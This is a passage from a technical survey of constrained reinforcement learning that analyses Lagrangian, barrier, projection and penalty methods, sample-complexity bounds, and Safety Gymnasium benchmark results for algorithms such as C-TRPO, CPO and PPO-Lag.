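The first term shrinks to zero over time, while the second is a floor that depends on the step size. The errors in return and cost are roughly proportional to the square root of Φ, plus a bias from regularisation. To reduce them to ε, Ding and colleagues set τ proportional to ε² and η to ε⁴. The floor is then about ε², and because the first term decays at the rate ητ, or ε⁶, the method needs about 1/ε⁶ steps. For ε = 0.1, that is a million steps times a problem-dependent constant. The guarantee applies to the last policy, so the agent doesn't need to store or mix earlier ones.

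With several constraints, it is harder to rule out a small violation of each one. Müller and colleagues solve this by allowing much larger multipliers than usual. If a policy violates one constraint by v, raising that constraint's multiplier to λ_max lowers the Lagrangian by about λ_max · v. Near a saddle point this reduction can't exceed a fixed amount, so v is at most that amount divided by λ_max. But the larger multipliers increase the bias from regularisation to about τλ_max, and the guarantee then requires on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ steps.

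They then drop the assumption that values are known exactly. Their algorithm estimates the rewards, costs and transitions from experience, adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and makes one regularised update per episode. They prove that its regret without cancellation grows at most as K^0.93, for both return and cost, which answers Efroni and colleagues' question. With the theorem's parameters, the bound on the average violation falls only as K^(−1/14), so halving it takes about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as many episodes.

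In practice the method did better than this. On a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard method kept violating the constraint, and changing its step size altered the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The regularised method stabilised, but Müller and colleagues chose its parameters by trial because the theoretical values would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit. They also had to choose a reward and a constraint that conflict, since randomly drawn ones seldom do.

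### Two faster variants

Ding and colleagues also analyse an "optimistic" method without regularisation. Each step first predicts the next policy and multiplier using the previous gradients, then makes the real update using the gradients at the predicted point. The prediction counteracts the circling. The distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per step, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps.

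The theorem has stricter assumptions. All optimal policies must have the same state visitation frequencies, and every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, which already excludes the two-decision example. The constant factor can also be very close to one. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, but Ding and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiment.

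The other variant changes the Lagrangian itself. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, choose each policy to maximise

V_r(π) − max(0, λ + η · (V_c(π) − ξ))² / (2η),

and then replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (V_c(π) − ξ)). The squared term removes the tie at λ = 2 in the example. With η = 10 and λ = 0 at the start, the first policy is q = 0.45, which raises λ to 2. The second policy is q = 0.25, and neither value changes again.

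In an unknown environment, this method's regret over K episodes, counted without cancellation, grows only as √K, so four times as many episodes halve the average violation. The agent must know in advance a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on the margin by which that policy's cost is below the limit. It first repeats this policy to gather data, and when the margin is small, the length of this phase grows as one over the margin squared.

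The algorithm's other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The squared term is not the expected total of any fixed reward, so the algorithm has to approximate each new policy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. With the step sizes in the theorem, the bound on the number of problems in each series grows as the fifth power of the episode number.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

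Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the constraint before each update. The agent can't measure the cost of a policy it has not tried, so CPO predicts it from data collected with the current policy:

predicted V_c(π) = V_c(πₖ) + Σ dₖ(s) · π(a | s) · A_c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The sum is over all state-action pairs, and dₖ(s) is how often the current policy visits state s. The advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy. CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The bound δ defines a trust region, within which the predictions should be reasonably accurate.

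In the two-decision example, the prediction for a move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) is too low by exactly (p′ − p)(q′ − q). Starting from (0.5, 0.4), where the cost is 0.2, the policy (0.6, 0.42) has a predicted cost of 0.25, which seems just within the limit, but its real cost is 0.252. The prediction approximates the boundary with a straight line, so it leaves out the combined effect of entering more often and taking more risks. If one probability rises while the other falls, the prediction is too high, so the error is harmless.

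A formula with the new policy's visiting frequencies instead of dₖ would be exact, and this leads to a bound on the error. A policy within the trust region changes the frequencies by at most γ√(2δ)/(1 − γ) in total. Let ε_c be the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The worst-case cost after an update that satisfies the predicted constraint is then

V_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ ξ + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)².

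Milosevic and colleagues give the bound with a single factor of 1 − γ because they scale the total cost by 1 − γ.

This bound permits large violations when the horizon is long. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the policy may exceed the limit by 140, so the guarantee is of little use if the limit is 25. Bringing the allowed excess below 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the updates extremely small. The bound also assumes exact advantages. In practice, according to Milosevic and colleagues, CPO tends to oscillate around the boundary and overshoot it, because its estimates are noisy and the constraint doesn't affect the updates until the policy is close to the limit.

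### A distance that grows near the boundary

C-TRPO, the barrier method from the first section, puts the constraint into the trust region itself. It builds on a way of measuring distance called a Bregman divergence. For a convex function Φ and two points x and y, one draws the tangent to Φ at y and measures how far Φ lies above it at x:

D(x ‖ y) = Φ(x) − Φ(y) − Φ′(y) · (x − y).

If Φ is the negative entropy of the policy's actions, written as a function of the occupancy measure, this gives the average KL divergence that TRPO and CPO use. Milosevic and colleagues add a term β · φ(ξ − V_c(π)) to Φ, where β sets the strength of the barrier and φ is a convex function whose slope goes to −∞ as its argument approaches zero. (The paper prints +∞, but the slopes of both its examples, −ln x and x ln x, go to −∞.)

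Let u be the distance between the current policy's cost and the limit, and v the same distance for the new policy. Substituting the two examples into the definition gives the extra terms

u/v − 1 − ln(u/v) for φ(x) = −ln x, and

u · ln(u/v) − u + v for φ(x) = x ln x.

Both grow without bound as v approaches zero, as the barrier requires.

The algorithm needs a substitute for this divergence because v is unknown until the agent has tried the new policy. It predicts the new cost from advantages, as CPO does, and takes the tangent at the current policy rather than at the new one. With x ln x, the extra term becomes v · ln(v/u) − v + u. The table below starts from the policy (0.5, 0.4), where u = 0.05.

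| Cost of new policy | v | Exact term, −ln x | Exact term, x ln x | Substitute, x ln x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.0097 | 0.0077 |
| 0.245 | 0.005 | 6.7 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| 0.2495 | 0.0005 | 94 | 0.18 | 0.047 |

The last column never exceeds 0.05, because the substitute approaches u rather than infinity at the boundary. When βu is smaller than the size of the trust region, this term alone can't keep the policy away from the limit. The algorithm therefore relies on a separate rule that sets the divergence to infinity whenever the predicted cost exceeds the limit. With −ln x, the substitute would still grow without bound, but Milosevic and colleagues chose x ln x because it performed better in their experiments.

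### Guarantees for the ideal barrier method

The strongest theorems about C-TRPO apply in the limit of infinitely small steps and exact gradients, where the policy follows a smooth path, or flow. Milosevic and colleagues prove that if the policy starts in the interior of the feasible set, it never leaves the set and its return converges to the constrained optimum. If several policies are optimal, the path ends at the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by the new divergence. This policy reaches as few of the cost limits as any optimal policy does.

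These theorems assume finitely many states and actions and a parametrisation that can represent every policy, such as a table of action probabilities. Most neural networks used in practice cannot represent every policy.

A simplified version of the flow in the two-decision example shows how it can approach the boundary without crossing it. Suppose that the agent always enters, and keep only the barrier part of the divergence, with φ(x) = −ln x and β = 1. The distance u to the limit then changes at the rate −2u², which gives

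u(t) = u₀ / (1 + 2u₀t).

Starting from u₀ = 0.25, the distance is about 0.005 at time 100 and never reaches zero. The return is 1.5 − 2u, so it approaches the optimum of 1.5.

If the agent instead maximises the return plus a barrier term, μ · ln(ξ − V_c(π)), the best policy on the same edge stays μ/2 from the limit, however long the agent trains. C-TRPO avoids this bias because its barrier changes the path to the optimum but not the optimum.

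Unlike the flow, real updates take finite steps, predict the new policy's cost instead of measuring it, and estimate the current cost from a sample of episodes. The first two differences lead to a worst-case bound like CPO's, with δ replaced by the part of the trust region that the barrier term leaves. Sampling error matters most near the boundary, where the optimal policy usually lies. With a true cost of 0.245 in the example, the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.014, nearly three times the distance to the limit, so the estimate will often overstate the remaining room.

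C-TRPO therefore still needs its recovery step for unsafe policies. To stop the policy from staying near the boundary, Milosevic and colleagues run this step until the cost is below a lower threshold, which is 80 per cent of the limit in their experiments. They leave finite-sample analysis to future work.

### Projection and switching

A projection method first takes a step that ignores the constraint, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. In the example, the policy (0.5, 0.5) is on the boundary. A step of 0.1 times the gradient of the return leads to (0.7, 0.6), which has a cost of 0.42. If the method uses CPO's straight-line approximation of the boundary, p + q ≤ 1, the nearest allowed point is (0.55, 0.45), where the cost is 0.2475 and the return is 1.045, up from 1. Milosevic and colleagues describe PCPO, a version of CPO with a projection step, as more stable than CPO but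 worse at maximising reward.

A switching method increases reward while the policy satisfies the constraint and reduces cost when it doesn't. C-TRPO's recovery step is a switch of this kind. If the transition probabilities are known, a classical argument from convex optimisation gives a simple guarantee for switching in occupancy coordinates. Let d* be the best feasible occupancy measure and ε a small tolerance. At each step, the algorithm moves d in the direction of the reward vector r if the cost is at most ε over the limit, and in the direction of −c otherwise. It then projects the result back onto the occupancy polytope.

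A cost step always brings d closer to d*, since the current cost is more than ε higher than that of d*. A reward step does too, as long as the current return is more than ε below the optimum. If G bounds the lengths of the vectors r and c, and the step size is ε/G², each such step reduces the squared distance to d* by at least ε²/G². The initial squared distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, so this can't continue for more than 2G²/ε² steps. By then, some reward step must have started from a policy that is within ε of the cost limit and at most ε below the optimal return. (Return and cost are scaled by 1 − γ here.)

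This proof needs no margin and no multiplier, but it guarantees only that the algorithm finds a good policy at some point, not that the last policy is good. The policies may cross back and forth over the boundary throughout the run.

### Penalties without a learned multiplier

Penalty methods fix the weight on violations in advance, so they avoid the delay between a violation and the resulting rise in λ. The choice of penalty affects the solution. With the squared penalty β · max(V_c(π) − ξ, 0)², the best policy on the edge p = 1 of the example is q = 0.25 + 1/β. This policy always exceeds the limit slightly, because the penalty has zero slope at the boundary, where the return is still rising. Keeping the violation below ε requires β to be at least 1/ε.

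*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* proves that a method of this type reaches a global optimum even though the problem is not convex in the policy's parameters. For an expected-cost constraint, the penalty has the same gradient as an ordinary cost weighted by 2β · max(V_c(π) − ξ, 0). This weight serves as λ, but it depends only on the current violation, so it drops to zero as soon as the policy is feasible. The algorithm estimates the occupancy measure from a batch of episodes, computes the weight from it, and uses the same batch for an ordinary policy-gradient step.

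The theorem guarantees that, in expectation, the last policy is within ε of optimal and violates the constraint by at most ε. The algorithm needs about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε⁴ episodes each, or 1/ε⁶ episodes in total, and β grows as 1/ε. The theorem requires the map from parameters to occupancy measures to be locally invertible, which holds for tables of action probabilities when every state can be a starting state. It also requires some finite multiplier to close the duality gap, but the margin may be zero.

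The objective in this theorem is the entropy of the occupancy measure, not the expected return. The proof appears to require only that the objective be smooth and concave in the occupancy measure, and expected return is both.

### How much data a strict constraint needs

Convergence in the number of updates is a different matter from the number of episodes an agent needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study the second question for an agent that learns by running episodes of H steps in a problem with S states, A actions, one constraint, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases its return must be within ε of the constrained optimum. With high probability, and leaving out constants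 and logarithms, their algorithm succeeds after

SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes under strict feasibility.

The first rate is also the best possible one for problems without any constraint, so a constraint that allows small violations makes learning no harder at this level of detail. The second depends on the margin ζ. If the margin shrinks tenfold, the strict bound grows a hundredfold while the relaxed bound stays the same. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the formulas give:

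| Margin ζ | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 400 million |
| 0.1 | 4 million | 40 billion |
| 0.01 | 4 million | 4 trillion |

These figures omit constants, so they are useful only for comparison. The ratio between the two columns is (H/ζ)², so the strict guarantee needs about as many samples as the relaxed one only if the safest policy is nearly H below the limit.

The strict rate depends on the margin ζ because the agent has to aim for a tighter limit, ξ − Δ, to be sure of meeting the real one. Tightening the limit lowers the achievable return by at most HΔ/ζ, since the agent can meet the tighter limit by following the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best feasible policy otherwise. Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H) to keep this loss within ε/2. The agent then has to know its costs to within about Δ instead of ε. Replacing ε with Δ in the relaxed rate gives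 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which matches the strict rate up to a constant.

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm instead loosens the limit by ε/2. The loosened problem has a margin of at least ε/2 even if the original has none, so the multiplier stays bounded and the result does not depend on ζ.

For strict feasibility, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Liu and colleagues take the lower bound from a 2022 paper by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, who proved it for discounted problems with a generative model, a simulator that the agent can query from any state and action. Their bound is SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), which has the same dependence on the margin. An agent with a generative model can simulate ordinary episodes, so the bound applies to online learning too. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm also matched the best rates in both settings, but it needed the generative model.

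Individual problems may be much easier than the worst case. Lowering the threshold of the two-decision example from 0.25 to 0.025 divides the margin by ten, but tightening the limit by Δ still lowers the best return by only 2Δ, because the optimal multiplier is 2 at both thresholds. An agent that knew this could set Δ to about ε/4, if this is well below ζ, and would need far fewer episodes than the strict formula gives. The formula is realistic when a small margin comes with a large multiplier.

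The guarantee is for a mixture of all the policies used in training. Liu and colleagues prove it with a sum in which violations can cancel, so even in the strict case some policies in the mixture may break the limit, and the agent may break it during training. In the strict case, the algorithm also requires the value of ζ, which one can estimate beforehand by searching for the policy with the lowest cost.

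As the margin ζ shrinks, the computation required grows even faster than the data required. The algorithm runs a number of primal-dual steps proportional to H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) for each estimated model, so a margin ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many steps.

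## Experiments on simulated control tasks

Most theorems about constrained algorithms assume a finite problem or exact estimates. In most experiments, researchers train neural networks to control simulated robots, often in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks that Ji and colleagues introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Most experiments use an expected-cost constraint.

### Tasks, costs and thresholds

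In the speed tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The bodies include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In the navigation tasks, a small robot (Point, Car or Racecar) moves around a flat area and incurs a cost for entering certain zones or touching certain objects. Its task is to reach a marked place (Goal), press the right button (Button), push a box (Push) or drive in a circle without crossing a boundary (Circle).

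In the speed tasks, each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and an episode has up to 1,000 steps. When Milosevic and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint, its average cost on HalfCheetah was 976, so the agent was over the limit on almost every step. This cost is an undiscounted total; with γ = 0.99, a discounted total could not exceed 100.

Many experiments set the cost threshold at 25 for every task, which is much stricter on some tasks than on others. This threshold is about 3 per cent of unconstrained PPO's cost on Ant but half of its cost on PointGoal. Other experiments set each threshold at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, which gives a threshold of 465 on Ant.

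### Ten algorithms on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms at a threshold of 25, training each for 10 million steps with five random seeds. C-TRPO, CPO and the projection method PCPO restrict each update. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPPO-PID learn a multiplier, while IPO and P3O use a penalty with a fixed weight. FOCOPS and CUP combine projection with a multiplier.

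Each cell below gives the final return, the final cost and the cost regret, in that order. The first table covers the speed tasks. (One cost is missing for IPO.)

| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 3099 / 18.8 / 244 | 2834 / 20.0 / 105 | 5513 / 12.2 / 186 | 1669 / 20.4 / 1056 |
| CPO | 3107 / 25.1 / 1324 | 2824 / 23.1 / 1142 | 5570 / 16.2 / 117 | 1696 / 25.7 / 3568 |
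| PCPO | 1710 / 17.7 / 251 | 1228 / 17.0 / 81 | 4632 / 9.4 / 56 | 1285 / 27.8 / 1423 |
| P3O | 3123 / 21.2 / 11 | 3020 / 27.0 / 228 | 5492 / 4.2 / 0 | 1634 / 14.6 / 14 |
| IPO | 2962 / 28.3 / 1548 | 2811 / 27.4 / 2351 | 5887 / – / 580 | 1535 / 24.9 / 3958 |
| PPO-Lag | 3211 / 28.9 / 1768 | 3034 / 23.2 / 3340 | 5815 / 12.7 / 1299 | 240 / 38.8 / 5910 |
| TRPO-Lag | 3002 / 20.8 / 2774 | 2879 / 25.0 / 2547 | 5327 / 22.0 / 1110 | 701 / 13.7 / 6076 |
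| CPPO-PID | 3205 / 26.2 / 1417 | 3036 / 26.5 / 2094 | 5877 / 20.3 / 914 | 1658 / 18.6 / 3650 |
| FOCOPS | 2942 / 28.1 / 2258 | 2998 / 36.9 / 3473 | 5420 / 10.9 / 873 | 1671 / 25.9 / 3648 |
| CUP | 3092 / 25.1 / 3161 | 2917 / 40.7 / 4720 | 5678 / 24.0 / 509 | 1640 / 23.9 / 4850 |

The second covers the navigation tasks.

| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarButton | PointPush | RacecarCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
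| C-TRPO | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2460 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6300 | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2626 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1466 |
| CPO | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2532 | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6067 | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2701 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2247 |
| PCPO | 18.8 / 28.9 / 2674 | 0.1 / 41.4 / 7334 | 1.3 / 20.3 / 1825 | 6.9 / 15.8 / 4060 |
| P3O | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1215 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12134 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1368 |
| IPO | 6.6 / 25.6 / 3496 | −0.5 / 38.5 / 6571 | 0.6 / 23.7 / 2464 | 1.5 / 24.6 / 5927 |
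| PPO-Lag | 9.4 / 22.5 / 5136 | 0.3 / 39.2 / 22554 | 0.6 / 18.2 / 3465 | 30.9 / 31.7 / 6322 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.5 / 28.4 / 4095 | 0.0 / 24.4 / 10343 | 2.7 / 13.7 / 2828 | 34.6 / 20.6 / 4890 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.1 / 21.8 / 2234 | −1.2 / 23.8 / 3256 | 1.0 / 22.8 / 1981 | 8.1 / 33.3 / 2574 |
| FOCOPS | 17.6 / 33.7 / 5918 | 1.9 / 33.0 / 11359 | 0.7 / 24.7 / 2684 | 24.7 / 21.4 / 6032 |
| CUP | 22.4 / 45.2 / 11716 | 2.3 / 71.5 / 23726 | 0.5 / 35.6 / 3210 | 27.6 / 21.6 / 4775 |

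No algorithm finished within the cost limit on all eight tasks. TRPO-Lag came closest, exceeding the limit only on PointGoal, but it was safe mainly at the end of training. On Ant, its cost regret was 11 times that of C-TRPO, although their final costs were similar.

P3O was the safest during training on the speed tasks, with almost no regret on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper and little loss of return. On the navigation tasks it was too conservative to achieve much return, and on CarButton it was also unsafe. C-TRPO and PCPO also had low regret on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but PCPO's returns on Ant and HalfCheetah were less than 60 per cent of C-TRPO's.

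C-TRPO's advantage over CPO depends on the task. C-TRPO's regret was 70 to 91 per cent lower than CPO's on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 35 per cent lower on RacecarCircle. Their regret differed by at most 4 per cent on the other three navigation tasks, and C-TRPO's was higher on Humanoid.

Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, even though it exceeded the limit on three tasks. Their overall score is an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Eight tasks with five seeds each give 40 runs, so the score leaves out the ten with the highest costs. An algorithm could therefore exceed the limit in every run on two tasks without affecting its score.

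On CarButton, only TRPO-Lag and CPPO-PID ended within the limit, and neither earned any reward. Feasible policies therefore seem to exist, so an empty feasible set does not explain why the other eight algorithms failed. The results do not show whether any feasible policy also earns a good return.

An average can also hide episodes with high costs. *Sauté RL*, by Sootla and colleagues, reports the distribution of costs during training on a task where a car drives to a goal. With TRPO-Lag the average cost was 16.65, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. CPPO-PID's multiplier rule lowered the average to 13.72, but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lag. With Sauté RL the average was 0.22 and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost, so the episodes that did have a cost must have averaged at least 22.

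### Newer methods

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* tests C3PO, the version of C-TRPO that uses a penalty instead of the barrier, on the same eight tasks with the same threshold, number of steps and number of seeds. The table shows final return and cost, with unconstrained PPO for comparison.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | Unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043 / 15.0 | 3019 / 13.2 | 5402 / 887 |
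| HalfCheetah | 2458 / 13.3 | 2841 / 12.1 | 6583 / 976 |
| Humanoid | 5389 / 1.2 | 5746 / 12.2 | 6138 / 783 |
| Hopper | 1674 / 9.9 | 1621 / 17.7 | 1810 / 435 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 18.2 / 378 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 26.6 / 50.7 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 40.8 / 200 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.9 / 42.9 |

Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO performs better and satisfies constraints more tightly than earlier penalty and Lagrangian methods. That holds for their overall score, but C3PO exceeded the limit by a wide margin on CarButton and PointGoal. The results for CPO, PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and P3O match those in the C-TRPO paper, so they are not an independent replication.

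The last column helps to separate the effect of the safety constraint on return from the difficulty of the task. On Hopper, C3PO had about 2 per cent of unconstrained PPO's cost and 92 per cent of its return. On Ant, it had 56 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return. On PointPush, unconstrained PPO had a lower return than C3PO, so something other than the constraint must explain the low returns there. Ten million steps may be too few to learn to push the box.

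In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a barrier term to the objective so that the penalty begins before the policy reaches the limit. They also reward exploration near the boundary. They abbreviate the method to PCPO, but it is different from the projection method above, which has the same abbreviation. They used six seeds and set each threshold at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. Training took 10 million steps on Hopper and Walker and 30 million on Ant and HalfCheetah. The cells again show final return and cost, with the threshold beside the task name.

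| Method | Hopper (250) | Walker (333) | Ant (465) | HalfCheetah (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 1342 / 239 | 3572 / 313 | 3752 / 449 | 3747 / 432 |
| IPO | 1096 / 247 | 3138 / 344 | 3966 / 505 | 3835 / 476 |
| APPO | 1150 / 249 | 2798 / 336 | 3469 / 460 | 3373 / 449 |
| EPO | 1119 / 218 | 2672 / 318 | 2975 / 442 | 2680 / 429 |
| CUP | 1077 / 234 | 2649 / 293 | 3569 / 559 | 2494 / 369 |
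| FOCOPS | 1152 / 254 | 3084 / 386 | 3388 / 443 | 3111 / 518 |
| TRPO-Lag | 1307 / 259 | 2785 / 295 | 3444 / 467 | 3303 / 515 |

Only the proactive method and EPO, which adapts its penalty during training, met all four limits, and the proactive method had much higher returns than EPO. The proactive method's final costs were 3 to 6 per cent below the limits, as expected with a barrier term in the objective. Yang and colleagues report that on two circle-driving tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, while most of the other methods fluctuated around the limit.

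They also state a proposition that the total violation of Lagrangian methods exceeds that of their method by an amount that grows without bound during training. This can't be true of every problem, because both totals are zero if the limit is so loose that no policy exceeds it.

IPO, CUP and FOCOPS had about 30 per cent lower returns on Hopper with a limit of 250 than in the C-TRPO experiment, where the limit was 25. Raising the limit enlarges the feasible set, so it cannot lower the best achievable return. Differences in tuning, software or the version of the task must have outweighed the effect of the tenfold change in the limit.

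Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a technique from control engineering to reduce the multiplier's oscillations. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations and up to 67 per cent lower average costs than earlier Lagrangian methods. Lowering the cost is an improvement only while the policy exceeds the cost limit.

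### Sweeping the multiplier

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 10. They used four speed tasks and four navigation tasks, with ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. They also compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. The 2,480 runs took about 57,000 processor-core hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer.

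Each λ gives a return and a cost, and plotting these pairs gives an estimate of R(x), the best return for each cost limit x. On the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so a limit of 10 reduces the return much more than a limit of 30 does. On the Button task, the curve is roughly straight. On Hopper, it is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

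The measured Hopper curve cannot be the true R(x) for all stochastic policies, because the true curve is concave and the measured one is not. A mixture of a policy with a cost near 25 and one with a cost above 300 would do better than the policies in the middle of the measured curve. Training may have stopped at inferior policies there, or the smoothing over seeds may have distorted the curve. Preliminary runs with SAC produced different curves. The true curve depends on the task and the policy class, but measured curves also depend on the training algorithm.

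Spoor and colleagues use the slope of the curve to measure how restrictive a limit is, and caution that a restrictive limit does not necessarily make a task harder to learn. They attribute the steeper curves of the speed tasks to the different scales of return and cost. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would divide the slope by 1,000 without changing the feasible set, so slopes can only be compared within a task.

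The values of λ are also not directly comparable to the theoretical multiplier, because the experiment rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that both count equally at λ = 1. The equivalent multiplier is λ times the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's original length, and this ratio changes during training. In the two-decision example with p = 1, the return changes twice as fast as the cost when q changes, so the ratio is 2 and the agent would switch from always taking the risk to never taking it at λ = 1 instead of λ = 2.

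Return and cost mostly fell as λ rose, but the value at which the cost crossed 25 varied between tasks. Spoor and colleagues trained on each task with that value as a fixed weight. They compared the results with those from two learned multipliers, one updated by the standard gradient rule and the other by a PID rule. The table shows the average return and cost on the speed tasks with a cost limit of 25.

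| Task | Fixed λ | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1292 / 6.3 | 1683 / 24.5 | 1444 / 26.6 |
| Walker | 2669 / 3.0 | 3128 / 22.6 | 3132 / 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2862 / 4.8 | 2745 / 22.3 | 2965 / 16.8 |
| Ant | −2602 / 0.5 | 3387 / 27.8 | 3332 / 18.6 |

The fixed weight should have produced a cost of about 25, but the actual costs were between 0.5 and 6.3. At a looser limit, the fixed-weight runs on HalfCheetah had an average cost of 284 with a spread of 428, compared with spreads of 190 and 62 for the learned multipliers. This fits the theory, in which the best response can jump from one extreme to the other near the optimal multiplier. A learned multiplier can correct for such jumps because it responds to the measured cost.

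The best of the three methods varied between tasks and between limits on the same task. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits, such as 20 and 150 on Circle, or 5, 200 and 400 on Hopper. On PointGoal, none of the three methods met the limit of 25 on average. P3O, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID did meet it in the C-TRPO experiment, so the failure does not imply that the feasible set is empty.

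### Does PID control help?

The standard gradient rule adds up past violations, so λ stays high for some time after the policy becomes safe. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added two terms to this rule, one for the current violation and one for how fast the cost is rising. They reported less oscillation and better performance on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium.

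Later results are mixed. In the C-TRPO experiment, CPPO-PID had lower cost regret than PPO-Lag on all eight tasks, but its return on RacecarCircle was only 8.1, compared with 30.9 for PPO-Lag. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lag, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent advantage for PID control, but they tried only one setting, with the term for rising costs at zero.

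Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, too high a learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillations and too low a rate slows convergence. The PID rule replaces this one rate with three, and setting any of them too high can also destabilise training or reduce performance.

### Starting outside the feasible set

An algorithm that takes small steps may have no feasible policy within reach. In the two-decision example, the policy (0.9, 0.9) has a cost of 0.81. If an update can move it a distance of at most 0.1 in the square, the lowest cost it can reach is about 0.69, still above the limit of 0.25. In that case CPO, like C-TRPO, switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost.

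C-TRPO continues the recovery until the cost is well below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues tested this rule by running C-TRPO and CPO with and without it. The rule made both algorithms safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without the rule still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier accounts for part of the improvement.

An unsafe start also affects learned multipliers. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past violations grows rapidly if the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. Suppose the cost is 100 over the limit for 50 updates and then settles 5 below it. The sum reaches 5,000 and takes another 1,000 updates to return to zero, during which the penalty is too heavy.

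To fix this, the paper replaces the sum with a moving average that gives each new violation a weight w. With w = 0.1, the average returns to zero after about 29 updates. But old violations also fade from the average. If training settles, the average equals the current violation, and the multiplier is a constant times that violation. The multiplier can then stay positive only if the policy stays slightly over the limit.

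Cost regret gives some evidence about whether training starts from a feasible policy. P3O's regret on Humanoid was zero, so its untrained policies there must have been feasible, presumably because an untrained humanoid falls over before it can break a speed limit. On CarButton every algorithm had a regret above 3,000, but either an unsafe start or later violations would produce this. A direct test would train the same algorithm on the same task from both a safe and an unsafe policy, which none of these comparisons did.

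### Seeds, tuning and fixed constraints

Because the comparisons between algorithms keep each task's constraint fixed, they can show which algorithm performs better, but not which property of the feasible set makes a task hard. On CarButton, algorithms might fail because the feasible set is disconnected, because good feasible policies are rare, or because cost estimates are too noisy. All three causes would produce similar tables. Varying the threshold, the policy class or the starting policy while keeping the algorithm and task fixed would help distinguish these causes. Spoor and colleagues' sweep is an experiment of this kind, although it does not test whether the feasible set is connected.

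Training conditions can affect results more than the algorithm does. On Hopper with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lag had a return of 240 and a cost of 38.8 in the C-TRPO experiment, but a return of 1,683 and a cost of 24.5 in Spoor and colleagues' experiment. Spoor and colleagues trained for three and a half times as long and rescaled the gradients. A ranking based on the C-TRPO experiment would put PPO-Lag last on Hopper.

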